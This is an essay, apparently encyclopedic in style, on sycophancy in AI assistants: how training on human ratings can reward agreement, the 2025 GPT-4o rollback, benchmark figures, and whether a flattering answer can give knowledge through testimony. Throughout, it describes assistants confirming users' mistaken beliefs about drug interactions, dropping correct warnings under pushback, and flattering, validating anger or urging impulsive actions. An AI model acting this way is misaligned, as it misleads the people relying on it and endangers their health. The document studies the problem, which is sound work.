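# Sycophantic answers from AI assistants: knowledge, justification and trust

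## What is a user-pleasing answer, and what does learning from others require?

AI researchers use "sycophancy" to mean an AI assistant's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to believe or want, instead of giving its own assessment. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text. People ask them about health, money and family, and often include their own opinion when they ask. Sycophancy is therefore a concern for epistemology, the part of philosophy that studies knowledge and reasonable belief. People learn most of what they know from others, and it is unclear how much a person can learn from a source that tends to agree with what she already thinks.

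Suppose Maya takes a prescription tablet every morning and has just bought a cold remedy. She believes the two medicines are safe to take together, which may or may not be true, and she asks an assistant. She might ask openly whether they are safe together, or she might write that she is fairly sure they are and would like the assistant to confirm it. The second wording reveals the user's stance, meaning what the user appears to believe or want, whether she states it, hints at it or has shown it in earlier conversations.

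Suppose the assistant answers correctly whenever Maya asks an open question. If she instead says she believes the medicines are safe to take together, and they in fact interact, a sycophantic assistant may confirm her belief when it would otherwise have warned her. People rightly worry about this case. The case where the medicines are safe and the assistant confirms her belief is puzzling. Maya has a correct answer and a true belief, but the assistant might have confirmed the belief even if it had been false, so it is hard to say whether she has learned anything.

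### What counts as sycophancy

An assistant's "own assessment" can mean the answer the model gives to the same question when nothing in the conversation hints at the user's view. A pleasing answer is a single answer that comes from the sycophantic tendency, and it may be true or false.

In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) proposed that a single answer is sycophantic when three conditions all hold. First, the user gives a cue by expressing, openly or by implication, a belief, a preference, an assumption or a view of herself. Second, the answer shifts towards that cue by endorsing the belief, carrying on as though it were true, or leaving out a correction. Third, the shift reduces what they call epistemic integrity, roughly the answer's grounding in truth, evidence and proper correction. Unexamined premises, overstated certainty, missing caveats and omitted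 alternatives all count as such reductions.

The third condition distinguishes sycophancy from answers that merely look like it. An assistant that warns Maya kindly, and says it understands why she wants to get rid of her cold, is only being polite. If it agrees with her because the medical evidence supports her, its agreement is honest. If it revises its answer after she pastes in a passage from the package leaflet, it is responding to evidence. Li and colleagues exclude all three cases, and they also drop the requirement that the answer be false.

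Their rule is hard to apply to a single reply. If the medicines are safe together and the assistant says so, honest agreement and a pleasing answer can use exactly the same words. Independence is one of the qualities that can suffer, and nobody can judge it from one reply. To tell honest agreement from a pleasing answer in Maya's case, we would need to know what the assistant does when the question or the facts change. Li and colleagues tried their scheme on 48 items and call the result preliminary.

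Sycophancy differs from hallucination, the term researchers use when a language model produces statements with no basis in reality or in the available data. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, describe hallucination as an informational breakdown, whereas a sycophantic answer may be accurate and is defined by its orientation towards the user. If an assistant invents a clinical trial when Maya has given no opinion, it has hallucinated without being sycophantic. The two faults can also combine, as when the invented trial supports an opinion she has given.

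Du and colleagues divide sycophancy into informational, cognitive and affective forms, according to what the answer aligns with. In Maya's conversation, the informational form would be agreeing with her claim that the medicines are safe together. The cognitive form concerns her judgement or reasoning. It would occur if she argued that a remedy anyone can buy cannot interact with anything, and the assistant built on this without examining it. The affective form concerns her feelings. If she were annoyed that a pharmacist had told her to wait, the assistant would tell her that her annoyance was entirely justified, without asking whether the pharmacist had a point. Only the informational form involves a direct statement about the medicines, but all three can leave her more confident that she may take them.

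Li and colleagues list the ways the leaning gets into the text: direct agreement, acceptance of a flawed premise, praise or reassurance that distorts the user's understanding, and reversal under pressure without new evidence. Maya would meet the last of these if the assistant first warned her, she replied "are you sure?", and it withdrew the warning. Li and colleagues grade severity on two scales, the damage to the answer's integrity and the real-world stakes. For drug interactions the two can differ widely, since slightly softening a warning may be enough to lead someone to take the drugs together.

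Du and colleagues point out that people flatter to serve their own interests, while an AI assistant's flattery emerges from training data, objectives and design choices. A human flatterer can also steer the conversation towards an opportunity for praise, whereas an assistant's flattery is mostly a reaction to a view the user has already shown. The definition of sycophancy therefore does not require that the assistant intend to please.

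Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for different behaviours. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether they concern the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether they are explicit or implicit. Forty-four of the papers covered explicit agreement with a user's error on a checkable matter, which would include agreeing with Maya's mistaken belief. Only one covered implicit deference to the user's competence or character. Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. Most of the experts counted flattery and unwarranted praise as sycophancy, but they were split over softened feedback and avoidance of criticism.

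The disagreement affects how models are ranked. Ye and colleagues compared two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals. It ranked as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which tests whether models validate users and accept their framing when giving personal advice. Both results may well be right, because the benchmarks test different behaviours. Calling a model "less sycophantic" therefore means little without saying which behaviour was tested.

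### How training can reward agreement

After its first training on text, a language model is still a poor assistant, so developers train it on examples of good answers and then commonly use reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers give the model a prompt, let it write responses, rate these with a set of reward signals, and adjust the model to make highly rated responses more likely. When the ratings come from people, or from a second model that predicts people's preferences, this is training on human ratings. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

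Suppose some raters see Maya's question and two answers, and one answer warmly confirms her belief while the other warns her that she is mistaken. A rater who knows pharmacology will pick the warning, but one who doesn't may pick the answer that reads better, and agreement tends to read well. Training uses the ratings but not the reasons behind them, so it strengthens whatever the preferred answers had in common. If they had in common that they confirmed the user's view, the model becomes more likely to do the same.

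How much more likely? In a standard formulation, training maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty and Δ is the reward of the pleasing answer minus the reward of the candid one, then at the optimum

new odds of the pleasing answer = old odds × exp(Δ/β).

Suppose the starting model confirms Maya's mistake one time in five, so the odds are 1 to 4. If Δ equals β, the odds become about 2.7 to 4, and the model confirms her mistake about 40% of the time. If Δ equals 2β, it does so about 65% of the time. These figures are invented, but because the formula is exponential, a moderate bias in the ratings can become a large bias in the answers. If the reward for accuracy outweighs the reward for agreement, Δ is negative and training makes the pleasing answer less likely.

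The classic evidence that ratings lean this way comes from Sharma and colleagues (2023), who studied both the behaviour of assistants and the preference data behind them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) summarises this line of research, saying that certain kinds of sycophancy can strengthen after RLHF and that preference signals favouring agreeable responses might be the cause. It adds that most evaluations record where and how sycophancy appears without identifying a mechanism.

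An update of GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, publicly demonstrated user-pleasing answers in the spring of 2025. OpenAI began to release it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered its users and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

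In that first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In the fuller one, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and data freshness. OpenAI judged that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the formula, the combined changes increased Δ.

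OpenAI did not catch the problem before release, although some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company's standard evaluations looked good, none of its pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, and users in a small trial liked the new model. OpenAI relied on these results and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to expose the fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and users' approval had helped produce the fault. This causal account should be treated with caution, because it is the company's early assessment of its own mistake and describes several changes made at once, with no experiment that separates their effects.

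Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, doubt that factual sycophancy is mainly an attempt to win the user's approval. They gave models factual multiple-choice questions with an added claim in favour of a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed a source that the prompt presented as credible more often than they followed the user. Telling the models that only a private fact-checker, and not the user, would see the answer also made little difference. On their reading, models revise their answers in response to whatever the conversation contains, and are sycophantic when they give a user's unsupported claim too much weight.

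Shapira and colleagues then took models with openly available weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and disabled a tiny set of weights that support deference to users. The models deferred less, but they also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

These results count against the view that an assistant adjusts its answers to suit its audience. They count less clearly against the view that sycophancy comes from human ratings, because a habit reinforced by ratings could persist even when the user is a private fact-checker. Shapira and colleagues also found that an unsupported claim swayed the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Their tests cover only factual questions, so praise and emotional validation may work differently.

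### How sycophantic current assistants are

The same study gives some of the most recent independent figures. When a user asserted an answer that conflicted with the model's own, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 switched to the user's answer in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. These figures include improvements as well as sycophancy, because on half of the questions the model's first answer was wrong and the user's was correct. When the same suggestions came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, Opus 5 switched in 27% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 98%. So Opus 5 resists users partly because it tends to keep its answer whoever disagrees. An assistant like that might reject Maya's mistaken belief, but also reject the leaflet she quotes to correct the assistant's own mistake.

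In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (a developer's published report on the testing of a model), Anthropic reported that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though excessively discouraging or moralising responses had increased slightly. The 78% figure is compatible with the reported improvement, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still often follow users' assertions, and the tests may not measure the same behaviour.

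Anthropic has also studied real conversations in which people ask Claude for personal guidance, and the software developer Simon Willison quoted its findings in May 2026. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The figures and the classifier are both Anthropic's own, and the figures concern advice rather than checkable facts. Because the rate varies so much by topic, a person can infer little from the 9% average about her own conversation.

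OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, sets out seven main points about the model's safety, including cybersecurity, resistance to manipulation and the monitoring of its reasoning, but not sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does report substantially fewer factual errors than in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but that test draws on conversations in which users had flagged an error. Users are least likely to flag a false answer that confirms what they already believe, so this progress, though welcome, may be weak evidence about how often the model gives pleasing answers.

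None of these numbers is the probability that an assistant will wrongly confirm Maya's belief about her medicines. That probability depends on the model, the topic, her wording and how accurate the model's answers are to begin with.

### Belief, knowledge and the word of others

We need some terms from epistemology to explain what it would take for Maya to learn from the assistant that the medicines are safe together. Most of them are everyday words with more precise meanings.

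Maya believes that the medicines are safe together if she takes this to be true. Beliefs come in degrees, which philosophers often express as credences, or probabilities between 0 and 1. Her credence may rise from 0.8 to 0.95 after the assistant agrees with her. This describes her state of mind and leaves open whether the increase was reasonable.

Justification makes a belief reasonable to hold, but it does not guarantee that the belief is true. If a careful pharmacist checks a normally excellent database and tells Maya that the medicines are safe, Maya is justified in believing it, even if the database is, unusually, wrong in this case. A belief can also be true but unjustified, as when Maya believes the medicines are safe because she likes the colour of the packaging, and they happen to be safe.

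A belief can also lose the justification it would otherwise have, and information that takes it away is called a defeater. Some defeaters are evidence that the belief is false, as when Maya opens the package and finds a warning about her prescription tablet. Others only weaken the support for the belief. If Maya reads that assistants tend to confirm whatever users say they believe, she learns nothing about medicines, but the assistant's "yes" may now give her less reason to hold her belief. Many philosophers hold that information can defeat a person's justification even if she doesn't have it, as long as she ought to. If the warning was printed in large type on a box that Maya threw away unread, her belief is not obviously still justified just because she never saw it. It therefore matters whether ordinary users ought to know by now that assistants tend to please, because if they ought to,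 that tendency could weaken the justification even of users who are unaware of it.

To count as knowledge, a belief must at least be true. If the medicines interact, Maya does not know that they are safe, however good her reasons. For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers thought that any justified true belief was knowledge. In 1963, Edmund Gettier's paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* gave counterexamples that convinced most of them otherwise. A simpler case of the same type goes back to Bertrand Russell. A man looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. He correctly believes that it is three o'clock, and he has good reason to trust the clock, but he does not know the time because his belief is true only by coincidence.

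Maya may be in his position. Suppose the assistant confirms whatever a user claims about medicines, Maya does not know that assistants try to please, and the medicines happen to be safe. She consulted a source that seemed competent and ended up with a true belief. But the answer did not depend on the pharmacology, just as the stopped clock's reading did not depend on the time. A good definition of knowledge is therefore true belief that is suitably justified or reliably formed, and that is not true by luck.

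Luck undermines knowledge when a person's belief is true but, given how they came by it, could easily have been false. Luck in getting the evidence does no such harm, so if Maya happens to run into her pharmacist on the bus and gets expert advice, she can still learn from it. Philosophers disagree about what counts as "easily", and some have proposed tests based on what the speaker would have said, or what the listener would have believed, had things been different.

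Maya will take her medicines and come to no harm, but how she got her answer still matters. The practical reason is that she will have questions about other medicines and will probably ask them in the same way. Her method gave her the truth by luck this winter, so it will not protect her from a false answer next time. Plato gives another reason in the *Meno*. Socrates grants that a man with a true opinion about the road to Larissa will guide others there just as well as a man who knows it, but he says that true opinions do not stay put until reasoning ties them down.

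The remaining term is testimony, which in philosophy means telling someone that something is so, as a way for them to learn it. This includes a remark about the bus timetable as well as a medical opinion. Maya depends on testimony for her own date of birth and for what her tablets contain. When the pharmacist tells her that the medicines are safe, she takes the pharmacist's word instead of repeating the research, and if all goes well she comes to know something that the pharmacist already knew.

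In that exchange, the pharmacist had grounds for her answer, believed it, and gave it because of those grounds. Maya did not ignore any reason to doubt it. Philosophers disagree about which of these features learning from others strictly requires, and about whether Maya also needed a positive reason to think the pharmacist trustworthy. A pleasing answer calls nearly all of these features into question. For example, its source may have excellent grounds, such as the whole of the published pharmacology, but give the answer for another reason.

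Even a pharmacist who hates to disappoint customers makes an assertion when she answers Maya. She presents a statement as true, and Maya can hold her to account for it, complain to her employer or stop believing her. An assistant can produce the same sentence, but it has no licence to lose and perhaps no belief to express, so it is unclear whether it has told Maya anything.

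## Is a chatbot's answer testimony or an instrument reading?

When the words "yes, you can take those together" appear on Maya's screen, she can treat them as testimony or as an instrument reading. If she treats them as testimony, she takes the assistant's word for it, as she would take a pharmacist's. If she treats them as an instrument reading, nobody has told her anything, and she draws her own conclusion from an output that usually goes with a certain state of the world, like the number on a thermometer. Most people would not notice which they were doing and would end up with the same belief, but it would rest on the assistant's word in the first case and on their own inference in the second.

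If the assistant's answer is an instrument reading, Maya has to supply the premise that when the assistant answers "safe" about two medicines, they usually are. Without grounds for that premise, she has no grounds for concluding from the answer that these two are probably safe. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) quote the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who holds that relying on a thermometer is only as reasonable as one's own grounds for doing so, such as its track record or its maker's reputation. When one relies on a person, in his view, part of the support comes from that person. Maya's belief is therefore better founded if the pharmacist checked a database than if the pharmacist guessed, even if Maya cannot tell which happened.

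### The assurance view

In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) uses an example to examine what a person adds by telling someone something. A man visibly needs to know the time, and a woman tells him it is noon, but he gives her statement no weight. Unless he merely doubts her watch, she is entitled to feel slighted. She would have no such complaint if he had only overheard her telling someone else and ignored it.

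Hinchman explains the difference by describing telling as an invitation to trust. The speaker intends her listener to gain a reason to believe her simply by recognising this intention. He does not first have to establish that she is reliable. The reason is only prima facie and can be defeated, for example if she tells him the time and he learns that her watch runs fast.

Richard Moran defends a similar position in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005). He argues that a speaker makes her utterance a reason to believe what she says by openly taking responsibility for its truth. Moran thinks this kind of reason is fundamentally different from ordinary evidence. A rash on Maya's arm would be evidence of a drug reaction whatever anyone intended by it, whereas the pharmacist's statement gives her a reason to believe it because the pharmacist takes responsibility for its truth. Philosophers call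 this the assurance view of testimony.

An obvious worry is that people vouch for nonsense. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, interprets Moran as answering it in two steps. An assurance always gives the listener some reason to believe, but whether that reason is any good depends on background conditions, such as whether the speaker is sincere and formed her belief with proper care. Schmitt grants that an assurance can give someone a practical reason to trust, but he denies that it gives a reason that bears on whether the statement is true. He also attacks Moran's supporting comparison with promising. An irresponsible promise still binds the person who made it and gives the other party a good reason to rely on it, but an irresponsible assurance, by Moran's own account, gives no good reason to believe anything.

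Schmitt's objection is serious. The pharmacist's willingness to vouch matters to Maya largely because careful people do not vouch lightly, and that makes the vouching look like evidence after all. Still, the assurance view captures a difference that talk of evidence leaves out. Maya would have a complaint against a pharmacist who told her something false without checking, but not against a rash.

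If the assurance view is right, it is hard to see how Maya's assistant could give her a reason to believe its answer, because it is hard to find anyone who vouches for it. Sparrow and colleagues argue in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that we cannot hold a machine accountable for the worth of its outputs, for the same reasons that we cannot hold it responsible for its actions. They conclude that machine "assertions" can justify a belief only if someone accepts responsibility for them. The developer is the natural candidate, but Freiman and Miller discuss an objection that they credit to Goldberg. When a father takes his daughter's temperature, the thermometer's makers may have vouched for its general reliability, but they have not vouched for the reading of 38.2°C. Likewise, a developer may vouch for its assistant in general, but nobody at the company has considered Maya's tablets.

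### Whether a machine can testify

Freiman and Miller survey the case against machine testimony without accepting it. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds that the case assumes a testifier must intend to deliver the testimony, must be open to others' judgement as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something people can trust. On Annette Baier's influential account, people can trust only what can betray them. A bridge that collapses disappoints the people who relied on it, but on this account it does not betray them. Elizabeth Fricker, another philosopher who restricts testimony to people, calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", but concedes that a traveller who discovers that a machine is announcing the departures loses none of her basis for believing them.

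Each assumption has been challenged. Freiman disputes the need for intention by pointing to private diaries. Readers learned things from Sylvia Plath's diaries, which were published after her death, even though she had no direct intention of telling them anything. The example comes from Jennifer Lackey, who counts a communication as testimony if its audience reasonably takes it to convey the information. Lackey still restricts testimony to persons, but her definition doesn't seem to require that restriction.

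Freiman and Miller report an argument by Billy Wheeler about responsibility. A burglar who steals a diamond and a trader who buys it from him without asking questions both do wrong, but they break different norms. Wheeler thinks separate norms likewise govern speaking and believing, so a machine exempt from the norms of speaking could still supply something that a person then believes with or without justification. In Freiman and Miller's own example, a constable on patrol wants to know how his wife is. His question passes through a paperboy, a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour, and the answer "She's fine" comes back along the same chain. If the constable presses the paperboy, the boy can fairly reply that he is only passing on what he heard. We would still say the boy told the constable something, although he never vouched for its truth.

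The argument about trust is connected to the question of whether a machine can be insincere. Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that when a machine prints something at odds with its inner state, it has merely broken down, because nobody has given it a way to decide to mislead. Philip Nickel disagrees. He thinks a machine's speech is insincere when its function is to report the truth and its designer deliberately programs it to do otherwise. Freiman and Miller give the example of a recorded voice that tells callers they are third in the queue, when the designers chose that number to stop people hanging up.

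A pleasing answer fits neither description well. If OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode is right, nobody at the company set out to make the model flatter people, so Nickel's condition is not met. But the model had not malfunctioned either, since it gave the answers its training had made likely. A sycophantic assistant departs from truthfulness systematically, though no one decided that it should, and the philosophical literature on lying machines has no ready category for that.

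Freiman and Miller propose calling some machine output "quasi-testimony". A machine's sentence qualifies if its makers designed the machine to produce it in a way that feels sufficiently like human testimony, and if it follows a norm borrowed from, or similar to, those for human testimony in that setting. Read strictly, the second condition has an odd result for Maya. A pleasing answer that violates the norm would not be quasi-testimony at all, so she could not call it bad quasi-testimony, even though a human lie still counts as bad testimony. Freiman and Miller wrote before ChatGPT appeared, and their description of machine speech as scripted and tied to a fixed context no longer fits.

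Freiman's later concept of "AI-testimony" is meant for systems like ChatGPT. A person gets knowledge by AI-testimony if an AI generates output that states or implies a claim, an algorithm delivers it with no other human directly involved, the person experiences it much as she would a human's testimony, and the claim is true. Taken literally, these conditions are too generous. An assistant that says yes to everyone meets all of them if the medicines happen to be safe, so Maya would gain knowledge from it as easily as from a careful pharmacist, even though her belief would be true by luck, much like that of the man with the stopped clock. A more charitable interpretation is that Freiman wants to identify one way people can get knowledge and leaves it to other theories to say when they do. He assigns responsibility to the people and institutions behind the system, but admits that so many are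 involved that it is hard to say which of them is responsible.

Others doubt that a new term is the answer. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepts machine testimony and considers "quasi-testimony" unnecessary. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, argues that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why people have conflicting intuitions about them. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, proposes that philosophers model AI systems as human testifiers without claiming that they are, much as a scientist uses an analogy while keeping track of where it fails. Bell lists sycophancy among the features that affect whether people are justified in relying on such systems.

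Bell's approach suits this problem because it lets us learn something from comparing a flattering pharmacist with a flattering assistant before anyone has settled what assertion is. It also requires us to explain how the two differ. The pharmacist knows that she is shading the truth and could stop, but we cannot assume either of the assistant.

### Informants and mere sources

A different argument for the testimony reading starts from what people do. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) uses a distinction that Miranda Fricker took from Edward Craig, between an informant, who conveys information, and a mere source, which is a state of affairs from which an inquirer can glean it. We treat a thermometer as a mere source, so we check its calibration and never ask whether it is honest.

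Petruzella observes that people behave toward AI assistants as they do toward informants. They argue with the answers, treat "you're right, I was mistaken" as a real correction, expect consistency, and get annoyed by evasion. He concludes that users have already taken on the commitments that go with treating something as a speaker. He mainly criticizes the habit of dropping this treatment when an AI system describes its own inner states, but his observation about everyday use also applies to Maya.

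He acknowledges that his evidence falls short of formal social science, and that some careful users do treat every output as data to check. Treating something as an informant also does not make it one. And people's behaviour is less consistent than his list suggests. If Maya reads the assistant's answer, ignores it and telephones the pharmacy, nobody will think she has slighted the assistant, but by Hinchman's test she would have slighted a person who had told her the same thing.

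Sycophancy also undermines the practices that Petruzella describes. Asking an informant "are you sure?" is useful because it makes her recheck her reasons, and if she then changes her mind, she has found something wrong. When Maya asks a sycophantic assistant the same question and it withdraws a correct warning, it seems to have found a mistake too, but nothing new had come up except her doubt. So a user who treats the assistant as an informant will misread its answer when she is trying hardest to check it.

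### Can one learn from a source that does not know?

Suppose for now that the assistant does testify. According to a well-known principle about testimony, if a listener knows something solely because a speaker told her, then the speaker knew it too. This seems to show that Maya can learn nothing from the assistant. Baggio examines the principle as one of a family in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*.

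Closure principles describe how knowledge extends from an argument's premises to its conclusion. Counter-closure principles describe what must have been known at the source. If Maya knows a conclusion only because she inferred it from a premise, she must have known the premise, and if she knows something only because someone told her, that person must have known it. Both counter-closure principles are based on the idea that inference and testimony can transmit knowledge but cannot create it.

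If an assistant has no beliefs, and knowledge requires belief, then it knows nothing. By the principle for testimony, nobody can come to know anything solely from what it tells them. This argument would rule out learning from a candid, well-informed answer as well as from a pleasing one, yet many people seem to learn from assistants every day.

Treating the answer as an instrument reading avoids the principle for testimony, since nobody supposes that a thermometer knows the temperature. But Maya is then making an inference, and the principle for inference requires her to know her premise, that what the assistant calls "safe" is usually safe. If that is false for questions in which the user states her opinion, Maya does not know it, and the principle implies that she does not know the conclusion either.

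Baggio thinks the principle for inference is mistaken, and uses an example from Ted Warfield. A man has a meeting at 7 p.m. He looks at his excellent watch, concludes that it is exactly 2:58, and infers that he is not late. It is actually 2:57. His premise is false, yet surely he knows that he is not late. Baggio contrasts this with a case adapted from Keith Lehrer. A student sees her classmate Nogot driving a Ford that he claims to own, and infers that someone in the class owns a Ford. Nogot does not own one, but another classmate, Havit, does. Her conclusion is true, but it does not count as knowledge.

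According to Baggio, the difference is that the man could still support his conclusion if he discovered his mistake. He could rely on the nearby premise that it is about 2:58, which is true. The student has no comparable premise, because all her evidence concerned Nogot.

This test applies to Maya if she reasons from the premise that the assistant assessed her two medicines, when it only followed her lead. If its reply was only a cheerful yes, learning the truth would leave her with nothing to replace that premise, like the student. If the reply also correctly reproduced the relevant passage of the package leaflet, and she can recognise it as such, she has something to fall back on, like the man with the watch. A false premise about where the answer came from is therefore not always fatal, but for a bare confirmation it probably is.

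The standard counterexamples for testimony are Lackey's teachers, who pass on well-researched science that they reject. Baggio also discusses such cases and argues that sources without the corresponding mental states can still generate knowledge for others. If he is right, the assistant's lack of knowledge does not by itself prevent Maya from learning.

A weaker principle, associated with Paul Faulkner, requires only that the first person in a chain of testimony knows the claim being passed on. A candid assistant might meet this requirement, because pharmacologists know which drugs interact and write it down, and the assistant relays what they wrote. It is debatable, though, whether training on billions of sentences counts as relaying any of them. A pleasing answer fails the requirement because the first person in the chain is Maya herself. She introduced the claim that the medicines are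 safe without knowing that it was true, and the assistant repeated it to her.

### What the choice changes for a pleasing answer

On the testimony reading, a pleasing answer is a problem between speaker and listener. Hinchman says that a listener abuses an act of telling by refusing without cause to regard the speaker as worthy of trust, and that a speaker abuses it by failing to live up to the trust she has invited. If a listener challenges her and she cannot give a reason for what she said, she has culpably misled him. By this standard a pleasing answer is an abuse even when it is true, because the chatbot invites Maya to trust that someone has considered her medicines when the answer is based on her own opinion.

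A natural objection is that an assistant cannot abuse anything if it cannot be culpable. In that case, its answer is like a counterfeit invitation, which has the wording and tone of a real one but nobody to honour it. That may be worse for Maya than an ordinary abuse, because she has a claim against a speaker who lets her down, whereas with a counterfeit she would have to look for someone to hold responsible.

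If a chatbot's answer is an instrument reading, a sycophantic answer does not betray Maya. She is distorting the reading herself, as she would by leaning on the kitchen scales while weighing flour, and the sensible response is to take her hand away. Freiman and Miller stress that knowledge from instruments depends on makers who calibrate and maintain them and on users who know and follow the norms of use. Even the world's standard second comes from a weighted average of several atomic clocks, which scientists compare and recalibrate when they drift apart.

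A sycophantic assistant's errors are harder to correct for than those of many instruments. Freiman and Miller note that car makers design speedometers to show slightly more than the true speed. A driver who knows this can allow for it, because the error always goes in the same direction. A sycophantic assistant's error goes in whichever direction its user leans, and its size depends on her wording and the topic. To correct for it, Maya would have to know how much her own wording had shifted the answer. She would also have to know that the assistant had not changed since last week, and ChatGPT users had no such guarantee in April 2025.

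Some conclusions hold whether we treat the answer as testimony or as an instrument reading. A confirmation that is true only by luck gives Maya no knowledge. If it is testimony, Moran's background conditions for a good assurance are missing, and if it is an instrument reading, it reflects her own opinion. Learning that the assistant tends to agree with its users gives her a defeater. How sincere or well-informed the reply sounds makes no difference.

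The distinction between testimony and an instrument reading matters if Maya has never heard of sycophancy. If the assistant's answer is testimony and the assurance view is correct, she starts with a reason to believe it and keeps that reason until something counts against it. If the answer is an instrument reading, she needs her own grounds for trusting it from the start. Her good experience with the assistant may not provide them, because it may come from open questions that didn't suggest an answer.

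The two views also assign blame differently, though less so than one might expect. The instrument view seems to leave Maya at fault for careless use. But Goldberg himself later accepted that the norms guiding an instrument's makers give its users legitimate expectations, and this instrument's makers gave it a conversational manner, the first person and a habit of apologising. Petruzella points out that anyone who wants to treat such a system as a mere source has to resist its design. People naturally tell a conversation partner what they think, so a developer that sells an instrument in that form bears much of the responsibility when they rely on it.

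## Does an insincere answer stop the user from gaining knowledge?

Suppose a pharmacist believes that Maya's two medicines interact but tells her they are safe because she plainly wants to hear it. The pharmacist is mistaken, and the medicines do not interact. Maya now has a true belief based on the word of someone who did not share it. Most people would say that she has learned nothing, and would probably blame the pharmacist's insincerity. If insincerity is what stops her from learning, then a sycophantic answer from an AI assistant cannot give a user knowledge either, provided that an assistant can be insincere.

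### The speaker-knowledge requirement

The principle about testimony that Baggio examines supports this verdict. Under this principle, a listener can learn something from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. Elizabeth Fricker defends the principle in *Second-Hand Knowledge* (2006). In *Testimonial Knowledge without Speaker Knowledge*, Yu (2026) quotes her as writing that knowledge gained through trust in testimony is "always and necessarily knowledge at second-hand". Knowing something requires believing it, so the insincere pharmacist, who does not believe that the medicines are safe, does not know that they are and cannot pass that knowledge on.

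Under the requirement, Maya can learn from what her pharmacist tells her only if the pharmacist knows it. Even then, she might not learn, because she might mishear the answer or have good reason to doubt it. Yu distinguishes the requirement from the milder claims that speakers usually know what they say and that testimony works best when they do. Because the requirement allows no exceptions, a single case of a listener learning from a speaker who lacked knowledge would refute it. On Yu's account, the requirement is persuasive mainly because Maya's true belief looks like luck if the pharmacist does not know.

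Philosophers often discuss the requirement alongside the rule, made famous by Timothy Williamson, that speakers should assert only what they know. The rule would explain why "How do you know?" is a fair question to ask someone who has simply said that the medicines are safe. But the requirement is about what a listener can learn rather than what a speaker should do.

### Speakers who do not believe what they say

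The best-known counterexamples to the requirement come from Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008). Carter and Nickel quote one of them, Creationist Teacher, in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*. Stella, a fourth-grade teacher, believes on religious faith that evolutionary theory is false. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her, and she thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports. So she consults reliable books, prepares careful notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her. Stella does not know this herself, because she does not believe it, but it would be odd to deny that the children now know it.

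Carter and Nickel point out that Stella explains and endorses what she says. A defender of the requirement therefore cannot easily dismiss her as a mere messenger, like the paperboy who told the constable that his wife was fine.

Graham (2016), in *Testimonial Knowledge*, retells the other case, Consistent Liar, in which a brain lesion compels Bertha to lie about the wild animals she sees, so that when she sees a deer she says it was a horse. A surgeon finds that he cannot safely remove the lesion and secretly creates another, which makes her mistake deer for horses and horses for deer. Now when Bertha sees a deer, she believes it is a horse, lies, and says "deer". Her beliefs about these animals are wrong and she lies every time, but what she says is nearly always true. She tells Henry, who knows nothing of this, that there is a deer near the trail, and according to Lackey he thereby knows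 it.

Lackey concludes that a listener needs the speaker's statements to be reliable, whatever the speaker believes. Stella's statements are reliable because she is conscientious, and Bertha's because two defects cancel out. Zimmerman (2008), in a review of *Learning from Words*, accepts this much. Lackey also uses Stella as a counterexample to the rule that one should assert only what one knows, since Stella seems to be doing what a teacher in her position should do.

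Yu thinks Lackey's case of Millicent is a stronger counterexample than either. Doctors have repeatedly warned Millicent that she suffers from illusions, which gives her a defeater for beliefs based on what she sees, although her eyes work well. She trusts her eyes anyway and tells a passer-by that there is a tree ahead. The warnings prevent her belief from being knowledge, but the passer-by, who has not heard them, seems to know about the tree. Because Millicent is sincere, nobody can object that she is not really testifying.

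### Must somebody in the chain know?

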